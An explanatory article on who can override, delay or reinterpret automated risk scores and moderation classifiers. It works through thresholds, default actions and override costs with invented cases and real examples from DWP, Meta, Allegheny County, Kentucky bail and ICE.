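# Automated risk scoring and content moderation: who decides when the tool's output is contested

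## Where people stand in a scoring or moderation pipeline

Automated risk scoring uses software to estimate how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome, such as fraud, reoffending or harm to a child. The risk score is a number or a band such as "high". Welfare agencies, child-protection services and insurers score people this way. Automated content moderation uses similar models, called classifiers, to estimate whether a post, image or account breaks a platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs classifiers on billions of posts a day.

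Organisations that use such tools usually say that a human can correct the result, but how much this helps depends on where in the process that person acts. Before any case arises, someone has chosen a threshold, the score at which the organisation starts to treat a case differently, and a default action, which is what happens if no human changes anything. A caseworker who opens the file a day later, or a judge who reads it after a year, can change only what those choices leave open.

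### Risk scoring, from claim to challenge

In a typical scoring system, an agency collects data on a case and a model turns the data into a score. A threshold sorts the scores into bands, each with a default action. A person then examines some of the cases, a decision takes effect, and anyone it affects may challenge it.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk-scoring model for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and in 2024/25 the department provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in a public register of government algorithms, the department trained a classifier on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that each new request is fraudulent. Staff review the requests that score above a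 threshold, as Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains.

Suppose a claimant, Amira, has lost her job in a bakery and asks for an advance of £380. A person could change her result at six points, the first three of which are numbered here. Before she applies, DWP staff have chosen which features of a claim the model uses and which score counts as high risk, in this case 0.70 (1). Amira has typed the wrong date for a change of address. If she or a member of staff corrects it in time, her score may be lower (2). Nobody does, and her score is 0.74, so the software refers her request to an official and her payment is delayed. The official reads the available information and approves or declines the request (3).

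He declines. Amira can make a new request, which another official may judge differently (4). Her Universal Credit claim still goes ahead, because DWP decides entitlement separately. She can also appeal in the ordinary way (5), and a court outside the department can rule on whether the department acted lawfully (6).

DWP states that there is "always a human intervention and decision". But the same record says that requests "approved automatically" were paid a median of one day sooner than those officials approved after a referral. Both statements can be true only if "always" covers just the flagged requests. With a score of 0.60, Amira could have received her money without an official's approval. Officials can therefore correct a false positive, a person the tool wrongly flagged, but they have little chance to catch fraud that the model missed. The exception is a random control group, some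 of which DWP mixes in with the high-risk requests. By comparing the two groups, DWP estimates that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection.

Officials refuse few requests relative to the volume of payments. Over three years they rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests, which directly saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. That count doesn't show how often officials approved a flagged request after reviewing it, which would help in judging the human step.

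A score can also determine who gets attention first. DWP runs a second tool over the messages that claimants write in their online journals, about two million a month. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the software searches for words and phrases that may indicate a pressing risk, weights them, and marks a message urgent if the total passes the chosen threshold. Nobody loses money because of that score, but a message from someone at risk could fall below the threshold and wait.

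### Moderation, from post to appeal

A post enters the moderation pipeline when a classifier flags it, when a user reports it, or when it matches an entry in a matching bank, a store of digital fingerprints of banned items. If the software is confident enough, it removes the post. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most of the company's removals happen this way, often before anyone has seen the post. Unclear cases go to human reviewers, and Meta ranks their queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

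Tomas, also invented, runs a page on local history. He posts an election poster from the 1930s that contains an ethnic slur, with a caption condemning it. A person could change his result at seven points. Policy staff wrote the rule on slurs, and other staff trained the classifier and set its thresholds (1). The classifier cannot classify the poster with confidence, so the post goes to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge (2). Meta sometimes gives reviewers a note on how people use a particular word, since the same slur can be an attack or a form of self-empowerment. A reviewer can also escalate a hard case to specialists in operations or policy, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (3).

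The reviewer misses the caption and removes the post. A removal can lead to a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards restricting or disabling an account. Meta's *Counting strikes* lists exceptions, including cases where the company has extra context about the violation. Staff who supply that context can spare Tomas the strike (4), but in this case he gets one. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a scheme in which a first-time violator of an eligible policy can appeal or complete a short course that removes the strike. The course clears Tomas's record but doesn't restore the poster. If he appeals instead and wins (5), Meta restores the post and cancels the strike. After the appeal, he can turn to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions (6), or to a court if the law gives him a claim (7).

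If the classifier had been more certain, software would have removed the poster with no reviewer and no escalation. The appeal would then have been Tomas's first chance of reaching a person, though a person might not have decided it. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta commits to having people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. It also promises an appeal for a single removed post, but does not commit to having a person decide it.

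An uncorrected mistake also counts toward later penalties. If Tomas ignores a wrong first strike, his next one within a year counts as his second. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties for Facebook: the first strike brings a warning, the second to sixth bring limits on particular features, the seventh stops the user from posting for a day and the tenth for 30 days. A newer page, Meta's *Disabling accounts*, describes harsher penalties. After five strikes, the company may impose further 30-day restrictions or remove the account. Strikes lapse after a year, but Meta can remove an account for one severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content.

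### Override, delay and reinterpretation

People can override, delay or reinterpret a tool's output. They override it when they depart from the output or the tool's default action in a single case, such as by keeping up a post that the software would remove. They delay it when they hold the case, or its effect, until someone has looked further. They reinterpret it when they change what a score leads to, or what label it carries, without changing the calculation. For example, an agency reinterprets every high score if it decides that "high risk" will now mean a phone call instead of a home visit.

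The table gives the usual holders. Organisations differ a good deal in how much of this they allow in practice.

| Who | Override | Delay | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor or developer | Seldom, since it works on the tool and not on cases | Can withdraw the tool or switch it off | Can supply the bands and labels that a customer starts with |
| Policy staff | In cases that reviewers escalate | Can require human review for a whole category | Set thresholds and what each band triggers |
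| Manager | Can approve, refuse or make an override | Can hold a case | Sometimes, by local instruction |
| Front-line reviewer | In the case at hand, if the rules allow it | Can escalate or ask for more information | Rarely |
| Appeal body | Can reverse the decision | If its rules provide for a pause | Can recommend a change of policy |
| Court | Can annul the decision | Can order a pause | Can forbid a particular use of the score |

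*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital example to show how the powers are spread across one organisation. A radiologist who sees that a scan-reading tool has produced a false alarm overrides it for that patient alone. A governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. The committee's and clinical lead's decisions help only future patients, so the current patient depends on the radiologist.

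Retraining differs because it changes the calculation itself. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment DWP published in July 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although officials rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them proved correct. The department kept the model in service and decided to retrain it. Retraining may spare later claimants a needless referral, but it does not help someone in Amira's position, whose request an official has already refused.

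### Disputes from inside and from outside

When a reviewer inside the organisation disagrees with the tool, she may settle the dispute in a minute by deciding the other way, since she has the file and some authority to act on it. Sometimes she can also record the disagreement. Staff who use DWP's journal tool, for example, can add their own flag to a message, which the department can use when it retrains the model.

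This kind of dispute can hardly arise over advances, because DWP does not give the official a risk rating or tell him that a model generated the referral. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, call screeners see a child-welfare score before they decide whether to investigate. Blind review makes it harder for the DWP official to defer to the model, but it also means he cannot object to the score or tell Amira that it caused the wait.

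The affected person is outside the pipeline and usually contests a decision only after a payment fails to arrive or a post disappears. Amira knows her own circumstances better than anyone, but she doesn't know about the 0.74 score. DWP has no separate procedure for requests that the model referred, so she could challenge the refusal but not the referral that led to it.

Her appeal matters beyond her £380 because DWP counts a referral as correct if an official then refused payment. If the official was wrong, DWP still records the referral as a success for the model, and it trains the model on past outcomes. Nobody inside the department has a reason to reopen the file. The same worry applies to Meta's newer systems, which also learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

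Regulators also come from outside, but they examine systems and seldom reopen a single case. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, investigated whether DWP's advances model disadvantaged certain nationalities. It took no further action after a site visit and a look at classified material, according to its report *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Much of its assurance came from learning that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. This is limited assurance, because a model can still refer foreign nationals more often if other features of a claim correlate with nationality, and DWP's own figures show that the model does refer them more often.

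### Approving, watching and setting the rules

A person can control an automated system in at least three ways. In the first, often called being "in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In the second, "on the loop", the software acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. In the third, a person sets the rules by choosing the threshold, deciding what each range of scores triggers, and deciding whether to use the tool at all. Legal definitions of human involvement do not match these roles exactly.

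Amira's official is in the loop for flagged requests. For requests that go straight to payment, people only watch totals and set rules. Each position suits a different kind of error. Someone who reads one file at a time can notice a mistyped date, but will probably never notice that the tool refers one age group too often. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug at the end of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A reviewer could have restored those posts one by one without finding the cause.

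Monitoring totals can also hide errors, depending on which total is used. Meta says its wrongful removals amount to less than 0.1% of all content that users produce. That allows up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. Because the percentage is based on all content, including posts nobody considered removing, it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong.

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models took over roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025 and that the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. In its announcement of the change, Meta (2026) says that people will still make the highest-risk decisions, and that the new models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points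 out that these are internal results with no independent check. Anonymous employees told The Guardian of "skeleton teams" and of legitimate posts disappearing, particularly in languages other than English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). A handful of insiders cannot establish an error rate, so the models could make fewer mistakes on average while users affected by a mistake have fewer people to turn to.

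In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) argue for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that automation should help moderators without replacing them and that humans should decide appeals. The second demand would require human decisions only on contested posts, which are far fewer than all posts.

Putting a person in the pipeline is not enough to ensure proper oversight. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can impair, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues warn that without the means to intervene, the organisation has an illusion of control, and the overseer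 is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers with all the powers they need can still misjudge when to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed some of its wrong prompts even though their other instruments contradicted it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a tool that would do better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human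 forecaster. Both results are years old and came from laboratory tasks with much simpler tools than today's, so they show that the two tendencies exist but not how common either is in a benefits office.

Instead of relying on a score or reacting against it, a reviewer can also redo all the work. Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Many began checking every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. DWP's blind referrals address half of the problem by hiding the score, so officials can neither rely on it nor react against it. An official can still suspect that a request was sent to him for a reason, but DWP also mixes in control cases, which make that suspicion less reliable.

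## Thresholds and default actions: deciding before a case arises

A reviewer's habits affect only the cases that reach a reviewer. The threshold and the default action determine which cases those are and what happens to the rest.

### What a threshold implies about costs

Take a case to which the tool gives a probability p of being fraud, or of breaking a rule. If the organisation acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each false positive has a cost, C_fp. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and each missed case, or false negative, costs C_fn. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C_fp, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_fn. Acting costs no more than doing nothing when (1 − p) × C_fp ≤ p × C_fn, which rearranges to

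p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the organisation should act once the probability reaches 0.1, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it should wait until 0.9.

The formula can also be used to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. The invented threshold of 0.70 in Amira's case makes sense if delaying an honest claimant is 7/3 times as bad as paying a fraudulent request unchecked. Staff who pick a threshold commit themselves to such a ratio even if they have never discussed it. They may often base the threshold on how many people are available to check requests. If officials can check 500 requests a day, staff set the threshold so that 500 requests score above it. The implied ratio then changes whenever the number of officials changes, although a day without money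 hurts an honest claimant as much as before.

The organisation sets the values for C_fp and the other losses in the formula, but other people bear many of those losses. The department's accounts include money lost to missed fraud but not the rent that a wrongly flagged claimant fails to pay. If the department counts only its own losses, C_fp is little more than the staff time for a check, and the formula gives a low threshold. A platform may be similarly tempted to count only its own losses, since the author of a wrongly removed post loses more than the platform does.

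Even an agreed ratio gives the right threshold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases scored 0.70 are what the tool is meant to detect. Calibration can fail when the cases change, for instance when a war fills a platform with footage unlike anything in the training data. Using a single threshold also means treating every false positive as equally harmful, although a day's delay is trivial to a claimant with savings and serious to one without.

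### One million posts

Thresholds are harder to judge when violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives one million posts in a day and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break a rule. Its classifier flags 90% of the violating posts and 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the flagged posts break the rule, a share known as the classifier's precision. The classifier still labels about 99% of all posts correctly, so its overall accuracy hides how many of its flags are wrong.

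If the platform removed everything flagged, it would remove 11 harmless posts for each violating one. By the cost rule, that is better than removing nothing only if leaving up a violating post is at least 11 times as bad as removing a harmless one. Many people would accept that trade-off for videos of child abuse, but few would for mild insults.

If the platform has 20 reviewers who can each check 200 posts a day, they get through 4,000 of the 10,890 flagged posts. If they take the posts in random order and make no mistakes, they find about 331 violating posts and clear about 3,669 harmless ones. The default action determines whether the other 6,890 are online while they wait for review. If flagged posts stay up until someone checks them, about 569 that break the rule are still online at the end of the day, when the next day's flags start to arrive. If flagged posts come down first, about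 6,321 harmless ones are still missing at that point.

Ranking the queue by likely harm improves on random order, and raising the threshold can also help. Suppose that at a higher threshold the classifier catches only 60% of violating posts but wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. It now produces 600 correct flags and 999 false ones, a precision of 38%. The same reviewers can check all 1,599 in less than half their day. They find 600 violating posts instead of 331, even though the number the classifier misses has risen from 100 to 400.

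If a platform removed 900 violating posts and 999 harmless ones from these million, more than half of its removals would be wrong, yet the mistaken removals would still be less than 0.1% of all content, matching Meta's figure.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Organisations with human reviewers commonly use two thresholds. The software acts automatically on cases that score above the upper threshold, does nothing about those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Meta's pipeline works roughly like this.

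The cost rule also applies to human review. If one review costs C_r, and we assume for now that reviewers are always right, review costs less than doing nothing when p is above C_r / C_fn, and less than acting automatically when p is below 1 − C_r / C_fp. If a false positive costs 10, a false negative 20 and a review 1, people should decide every case with p between 0.05 and 0.90.

If reviewers become scarce and the cost of a review rises to 3, the review band narrows to scores between 0.15 and 0.70. A post scored 0.80, which would have gone to a reviewer the day before, is now removed automatically, even though wrongful removal is considered just as harmful as before. At a review cost of about 6.7, the two thresholds meet at one third and no posts go to a reviewer.

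Reviewers make mistakes, and they are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer, a method that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described in 2018, takes account of this. Developers train the model on human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it refers cases to a reviewer when the reviewer is likely to do better. These may not be the cases where the model is least sure.

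For example, a classifier might be right about 85% of posts in a regional dialect and 60% of blurred photographs, while its reviewers, who speak the dialect, are right about 97% of the posts and 55% of the photographs. A rule based on the classifier's confidence would send the reviewers the photographs, whereas a model that has learned to defer would send them the dialect posts and keep the photographs.

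The method needs correct answers that are not just copied from the reviewers' decisions. A model trained on DWP's records, where every refusal counts as a correct referral, would learn that officials never make mistakes. A model's information about its reviewers also goes out of date when experienced staff leave.

### Allegheny County's preset decisions

In Allegheny County, staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child, but for some scores the software enters a default decision first. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The tool applies to reports that Pennsylvania law lets the county choose whether to investigate. A call screener gathers the details, and the tool uses county records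 to give the report a score from 1 to 20.

The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. The county also had to make this choice before any case arose, because it could not set a risk threshold until it had decided what counted as risk.

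Two policies, which the county calls protocols, set a default action based on the score. The table lists the rules as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described them in April 2024.

| Score and household | What the screener sees | Preset decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
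| Any other combination | The score | None |

Intake supervisors can override a preset decision, and the county says they regularly do. Outside the two protocols, screeners consider the score along with other information, and researchers have found that they do not follow it automatically.

The age limits come from policy, not from the model's prediction. At a score of 10, a household gets a preset dismissal if its youngest child is seven, but not if the youngest is six. Presumably the county considers a missed case worse when the child is younger, which means a higher C_fn for households with younger children.

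Hiding the number may keep screeners from reading too much into a one-point difference, but a screener who wants an exception then cannot tell whether the family scored 18 or 20.

Once the county has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The county concludes that the score does not affect decisions to open a case or remove a child. The score does not influence the investigator's own judgement, but it has already helped decide which families are investigated. A family wrongly screened in can still persuade an investigator who doesn't know its score, whereas no investigator meets a child who was wrongly screened out unless another report comes in.

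By 2024 the county had changed its policies on the tool several times, partly in response to front-line staff. It can adjust a band or an age limit again without changing the model, so the 2024 rules may no longer be current.

### From a pretrial score to a recommendation

American courts use pretrial scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. The scores don't include a recommendation, so many places add a decision matrix, a grid that sets conditions of release for each score. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, rates the two risks separately on scales from one to six, and each jurisdiction can draw up its own grid. If a defendant scores 3 on both scales, one county might release them without conditions while its neighbour requires weekly reporting. Both counties calculate the scores in the same way from the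 same record, but they interpret them differently.

Kentucky used a simpler scheme. Between March 2011 and July 2013, defendants with 0 to 5 points were rated low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate and those with 14 to 24 high, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Judges already saw the scores, but from June 2011 they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off, as summarised in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (*Algorithmic Help*, 2023).

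Only some cases came with a recommendation, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate its effect from that of the score. She found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her explanation is that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point out that the official advice was to be lenient if a released defendant commits a crime.

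But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges also differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. These results are compatible with Albright's, because Albright measured decisions on marginal cases and the brief looked at rates across whole states. A default may change the decision for a defendant near the threshold but barely change the state's incarceration rate, particularly when judges are independent.

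### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, have less independence than judges. They answer to supervisors, and their agency controls the tool they use. Since 2012, ICE has used a Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain or release people it arrests. An officer works through dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

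Evans and Koulish published the tool's rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after years of information requests and a lawsuit. The software rates a person's risk of flight and risk to public safety, then looks up the two ratings in a grid. From February 2015, the grid for people with an outstanding removal order was as follows.

| | Low public-safety risk | Medium public-safety risk | High public-safety risk |
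|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Detain | Detain |
| High flight risk | Detain | Detain | Detain |

ICE had edited the grid before. In January 2014, it replaced "detain" with "supervisor to determine" for people with high flight risk and low public-safety risk, then changed it back 13 months later. Until February 2015, it had also left decisions in the grid's middle cell to supervisors.

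The agency also changed the scoring, partly to bring the tool's recommendations closer to its staff's decisions. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. In January 2014, headquarters raised drug possession from low to medium severity and lowered the scores that placed a person in a higher risk band. A memo to field offices predicted that supervisors would need to override the tool less often.

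After ICE changed its risk scoring, a single drug-possession charge in the past five years was enough to rule out a release recommendation. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the changes on whom supervisors already detained, not on evidence that people rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes. But ICE also reduced the severity it assigned to petty larceny and illegal re-entry.

A supervisor could thus detain the same people as before while the override rate fell. Cases marked "supervisor to determine" carried no recommendation, so supervisors had no override to explain. A low override rate can mean either that staff trust a tool or that managers have adjusted the tool to match their preferences. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), the internal watchdog of ICE's parent department, judged the tool ineffective at determining whom to release.

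On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security said the change was meant to align the process with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). According to Vice, ICE pointed out that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, and officers could still override it. At the same time, ICE made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

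Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after the tool's release option was removed. Removing it halved releases, including releases on bond, from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions, even though officers had previously overridden release recommendations well over half the time. Officers had almost never overridden recommendations to detain. After the change, they did so only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

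Because the change was sudden, this is good evidence of cause and effect, though Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of ICE's changes to the flight-risk scores. Evans and Koulish cite a Reuters figure that detention of people without a criminal history tripled. That count also depends on how many such people ICE arrested, so it is weaker evidence about the tool.

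The change also meant that officers no longer had to justify detaining a low-risk person, because doing so no longer went against a release recommendation. They still had to justify releasing someone against the tool's advice. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 (3%) of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended for detention, according to HSToday's account of a later inspector general's audit. The auditors sampled 266 of those releases and found insufficient justification in 190. Their concern was reasonable, since 328 of the people released had a high public-safety rating, but a review of releases could not identify people whom ICE had detained without good reason.

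Local practice can be stricter than the tool. ICE's New York office departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time after 2017, according to The Intercept (2020). In a lawsuit, civil-liberties groups said that the office had released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and only 3% afterwards, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). ICE denied ever having a no-release policy. The groups also said that immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE detained, which suggests that many could have gone home sooner.

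A 2022 settlement required the office to consider release in every covered case. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), the groups' lawyers told the court in March 2025 that the office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025. A federal judge has since ordered ICE to comply, the plaintiffs' lawyers report in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

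In July 2025 ICE set a default that no risk score could change. It declared in a memo that a broad group of immigrants would be detained without a bond hearing and could be released only on parole, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The policy covered people who had lived in the country for years. A federal appeals court in New York rejected it on 28 April 2026, according to Montoya-Galvez (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*. On 11 May another appeals court became the third to reject it, according to The Forum Daily's *Policy Bulletin* (2026).

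### Meta's thresholds since October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military response, users posted far more violent and graphic content than usual. Meta lowered the confidence its classifier needed to remove such content, for posts in any language that originated in Israel or Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024), Meta did this to put safety first, and the change reduced missed violations where human reviewers were scarce. It also increased wrongful removals. Meta treated a missed violation as worse than before, and reviews had become harder to get. Under the cost rule, either change would have lowered the threshold for automatic removal.

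The case concerned an Instagram video from November 2023 of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Software removed it as graphic content. Software also rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence level was high, and no person looked at the post at either stage, according to the Oversight Board. After the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that it could not tell whether the video broke the rule by showing internal organs. Even if it did, Meta said, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

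The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. The case is weak evidence of that, since a post the classifier scored with high confidence might also have been removed under the old threshold. It shows more clearly that, under the two-threshold design, a post wrongly given a high-confidence score gets no review. The Board also doubted that the classifier could send a graphic video to a reviewer when the caption condemned the violence. Because the same kind of score decided the appeal, the user got no second opinion.

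Meta adjusted other defaults too. It used matching banks to remove copies of videos that its specialist teams had judged to be violations, but changed what a match meant for the account by withholding the usual strikes. After reversing its decision on the hospital video, Meta added it to a different bank, so that identical copies would stay up for adults behind a warning screen without another decision by staff.

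By default, Meta did not recommend posts with a warning screen to other users. The Oversight Board objected that this unnecessarily limited the reach of content of very high public interest. It made the same objection in a companion case about hostages kidnapped from Israel, in which Meta had restored a post after making an exception to its rules. The lower thresholds were supposed to be temporary, but Meta had not restored the old ones by 11 December 2023.

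In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would focus automated scanning on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. It would also require much more confidence before removing content. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

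Meta's new approach reversed the default for a class of posts. Previously, the author of a wrongly removed post had to object to get it back. Now a borderline insult stays up until somebody reports it, so more of the work falls on the people it targets. Meta's choice of threshold determines the burden on each group.

Meta still divides posts by severity in 2026, but language models are taking over much of its human review, so an uncertain post may now go from one model to another without reaching a person.

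## Who may override a score, in which direction and at what cost

When a case reaches a person, the organisation's rules determine how hard it is to override the tool. Two benefit offices might use the same model and threshold, but one lets an official reverse a recommendation with a click, while the other requires a written paragraph and a manager's signature. The second office will probably record fewer overrides, even if its tool makes just as many mistakes.

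### The rules that make up an override

Front-line staff may lack the power to override a score. In Allegheny County an intake supervisor overrides a preset decision, so a call screener who disagrees has to persuade someone who didn't take the call. Some rules also allow changes in only one direction. Spanish police officers can raise but not lower the risk level that software assigns to a woman who has reported her partner.

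An organisation can ask reviewers for a written reason, a second signature or both, either on every decision or only on overrides. A written reason records what the reviewer saw and the tool missed, which can help staff repair the tool, and a second signature spreads the responsibility. Both take time, which matters to a reviewer with 60 files waiting.

A reviewer also takes less risk with a decision she can undo next week, so it matters how long the software leaves each choice open. What the software logs matters too. If it stores a reason for every override and none for acceptances, managers can later audit the overrides but have little to examine in the other files. The auditors who criticised ICE's poorly justified releases worked from that kind of record.

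### What disagreement costs the reviewer

A simple model shows how these rules change decisions. A reviewer has read the file and believes that the tool's output is wrong with probability q. If she overrides a wrong output, she gains B, which includes the good she does and any blame she avoids. If she overrides a correct one, she loses R, the personal cost of having been wrong. Overriding also takes E more effort than accepting. She overrides when the expected benefit exceeds the effort plus the expected personal cost:

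q × B > E + (1 − q) × R, which rearranges to q > (E + R) / (B + R).

We can measure each benefit and cost by the minutes of working time she would give up to get or avoid it. Suppose B and R are both 40. If accepting and overriding take equal effort, E is 0 and she overrides whenever q is above 0.50, so she chooses whichever answer she finds more likely. If the office requires a written reason for overrides, which takes her 12 minutes, E becomes 12 and she overrides only when q is above 52/80, or 0.65. If the office requires the reason when she accepts instead, E becomes −12 and she overrides whenever q is above 0.35.

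Suppose she gets 1,000 outputs. She puts q, the probability that an output is wrong, at 0.1 for 600 of them, 0.4 for 200, 0.6 for 120 and 0.9 for 80. Suppose also that her estimates are accurate, so 284 of the outputs are wrong.

| Reason required for | q needed to override | Overrides | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice, or both | 0.50 | 200 | 140 | 56 | 196 |
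| Overrides only | 0.65 | 80 | 212 | 8 | 220 |
| Acceptances only | 0.35 | 400 | 60 | 176 | 236 |

Requiring the reviewer to give a reason only for overrides cuts overrides from 200 to 80, although neither the tool nor the reviewer's opinion of any file has changed. Total errors rise only from 196 to 220, but they now affect different people. If the tool recommends enforcement, 72 more people face a wrong recommendation that the reviewer did not override, while the agency loses 48 fewer correct recommendations to overrides. An agency that looks only at bad overrides would see them fall from 56 to 8 and count that as an improvement.

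Requiring a reason for both choices removes the tilt, but at 12 minutes each, the reasons would take 200 hours per 1,000 cases, compared with 16 hours if only overrides need one. If a shorter form cuts the time to six minutes, the reviewer needs a q above 0.575 to override, so she goes back to overriding the 120 cases at 0.6.

Requiring a second signature can deter a reviewer more than the writing does. If a manager approves half of all override requests regardless of merit, the reviewer still spends 12 minutes on each one, so she makes a request only when q is above 0.80. Fear of blame has a similar effect even without paperwork. With E at 0, raising R from 40 to 100 raises the threshold for q from 0.50 to about 0.71. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail results also involves R, because a judge who follows a lenient recommendation has less to fear from being wrong.

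So far the reviewer has read every file, but she may decide not to. If she accepts every output unread, all 284 wrong ones stand. In the office that requires no reasons, reading lets her make 200 worthwhile overrides, and their value to her averages 3.5 minutes per file. In the office that requires a reason for each override, that value drops to 1.6 minutes. If reading a file takes two minutes, she reads the files in the first office and accepts the outputs unread in the second.

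These numbers are invented, and reviewers don't calculate like this. Many would correct an obvious injustice however long it took, which amounts to a very large B. Having to write a reason may also make a reviewer think harder and judge q better, which the model leaves out. The model does predict which way a one-sided rule shifts decisions, and that the shift is largest in doubtful cases.

### IPIC: a reason to reject, none to accept

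The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration enforcement case staff should take up next. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC applies "business rules" to the widest possible pool of records. Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions and recommends the next action to consider. Managers can narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the results appear in order of priority. The Home Office wrote the rules itself and says that the tool "is not trained", according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). IPIC therefore ranks cases but is not a risk score of the kind DWP uses, though its users also have to decide whether to follow the output.

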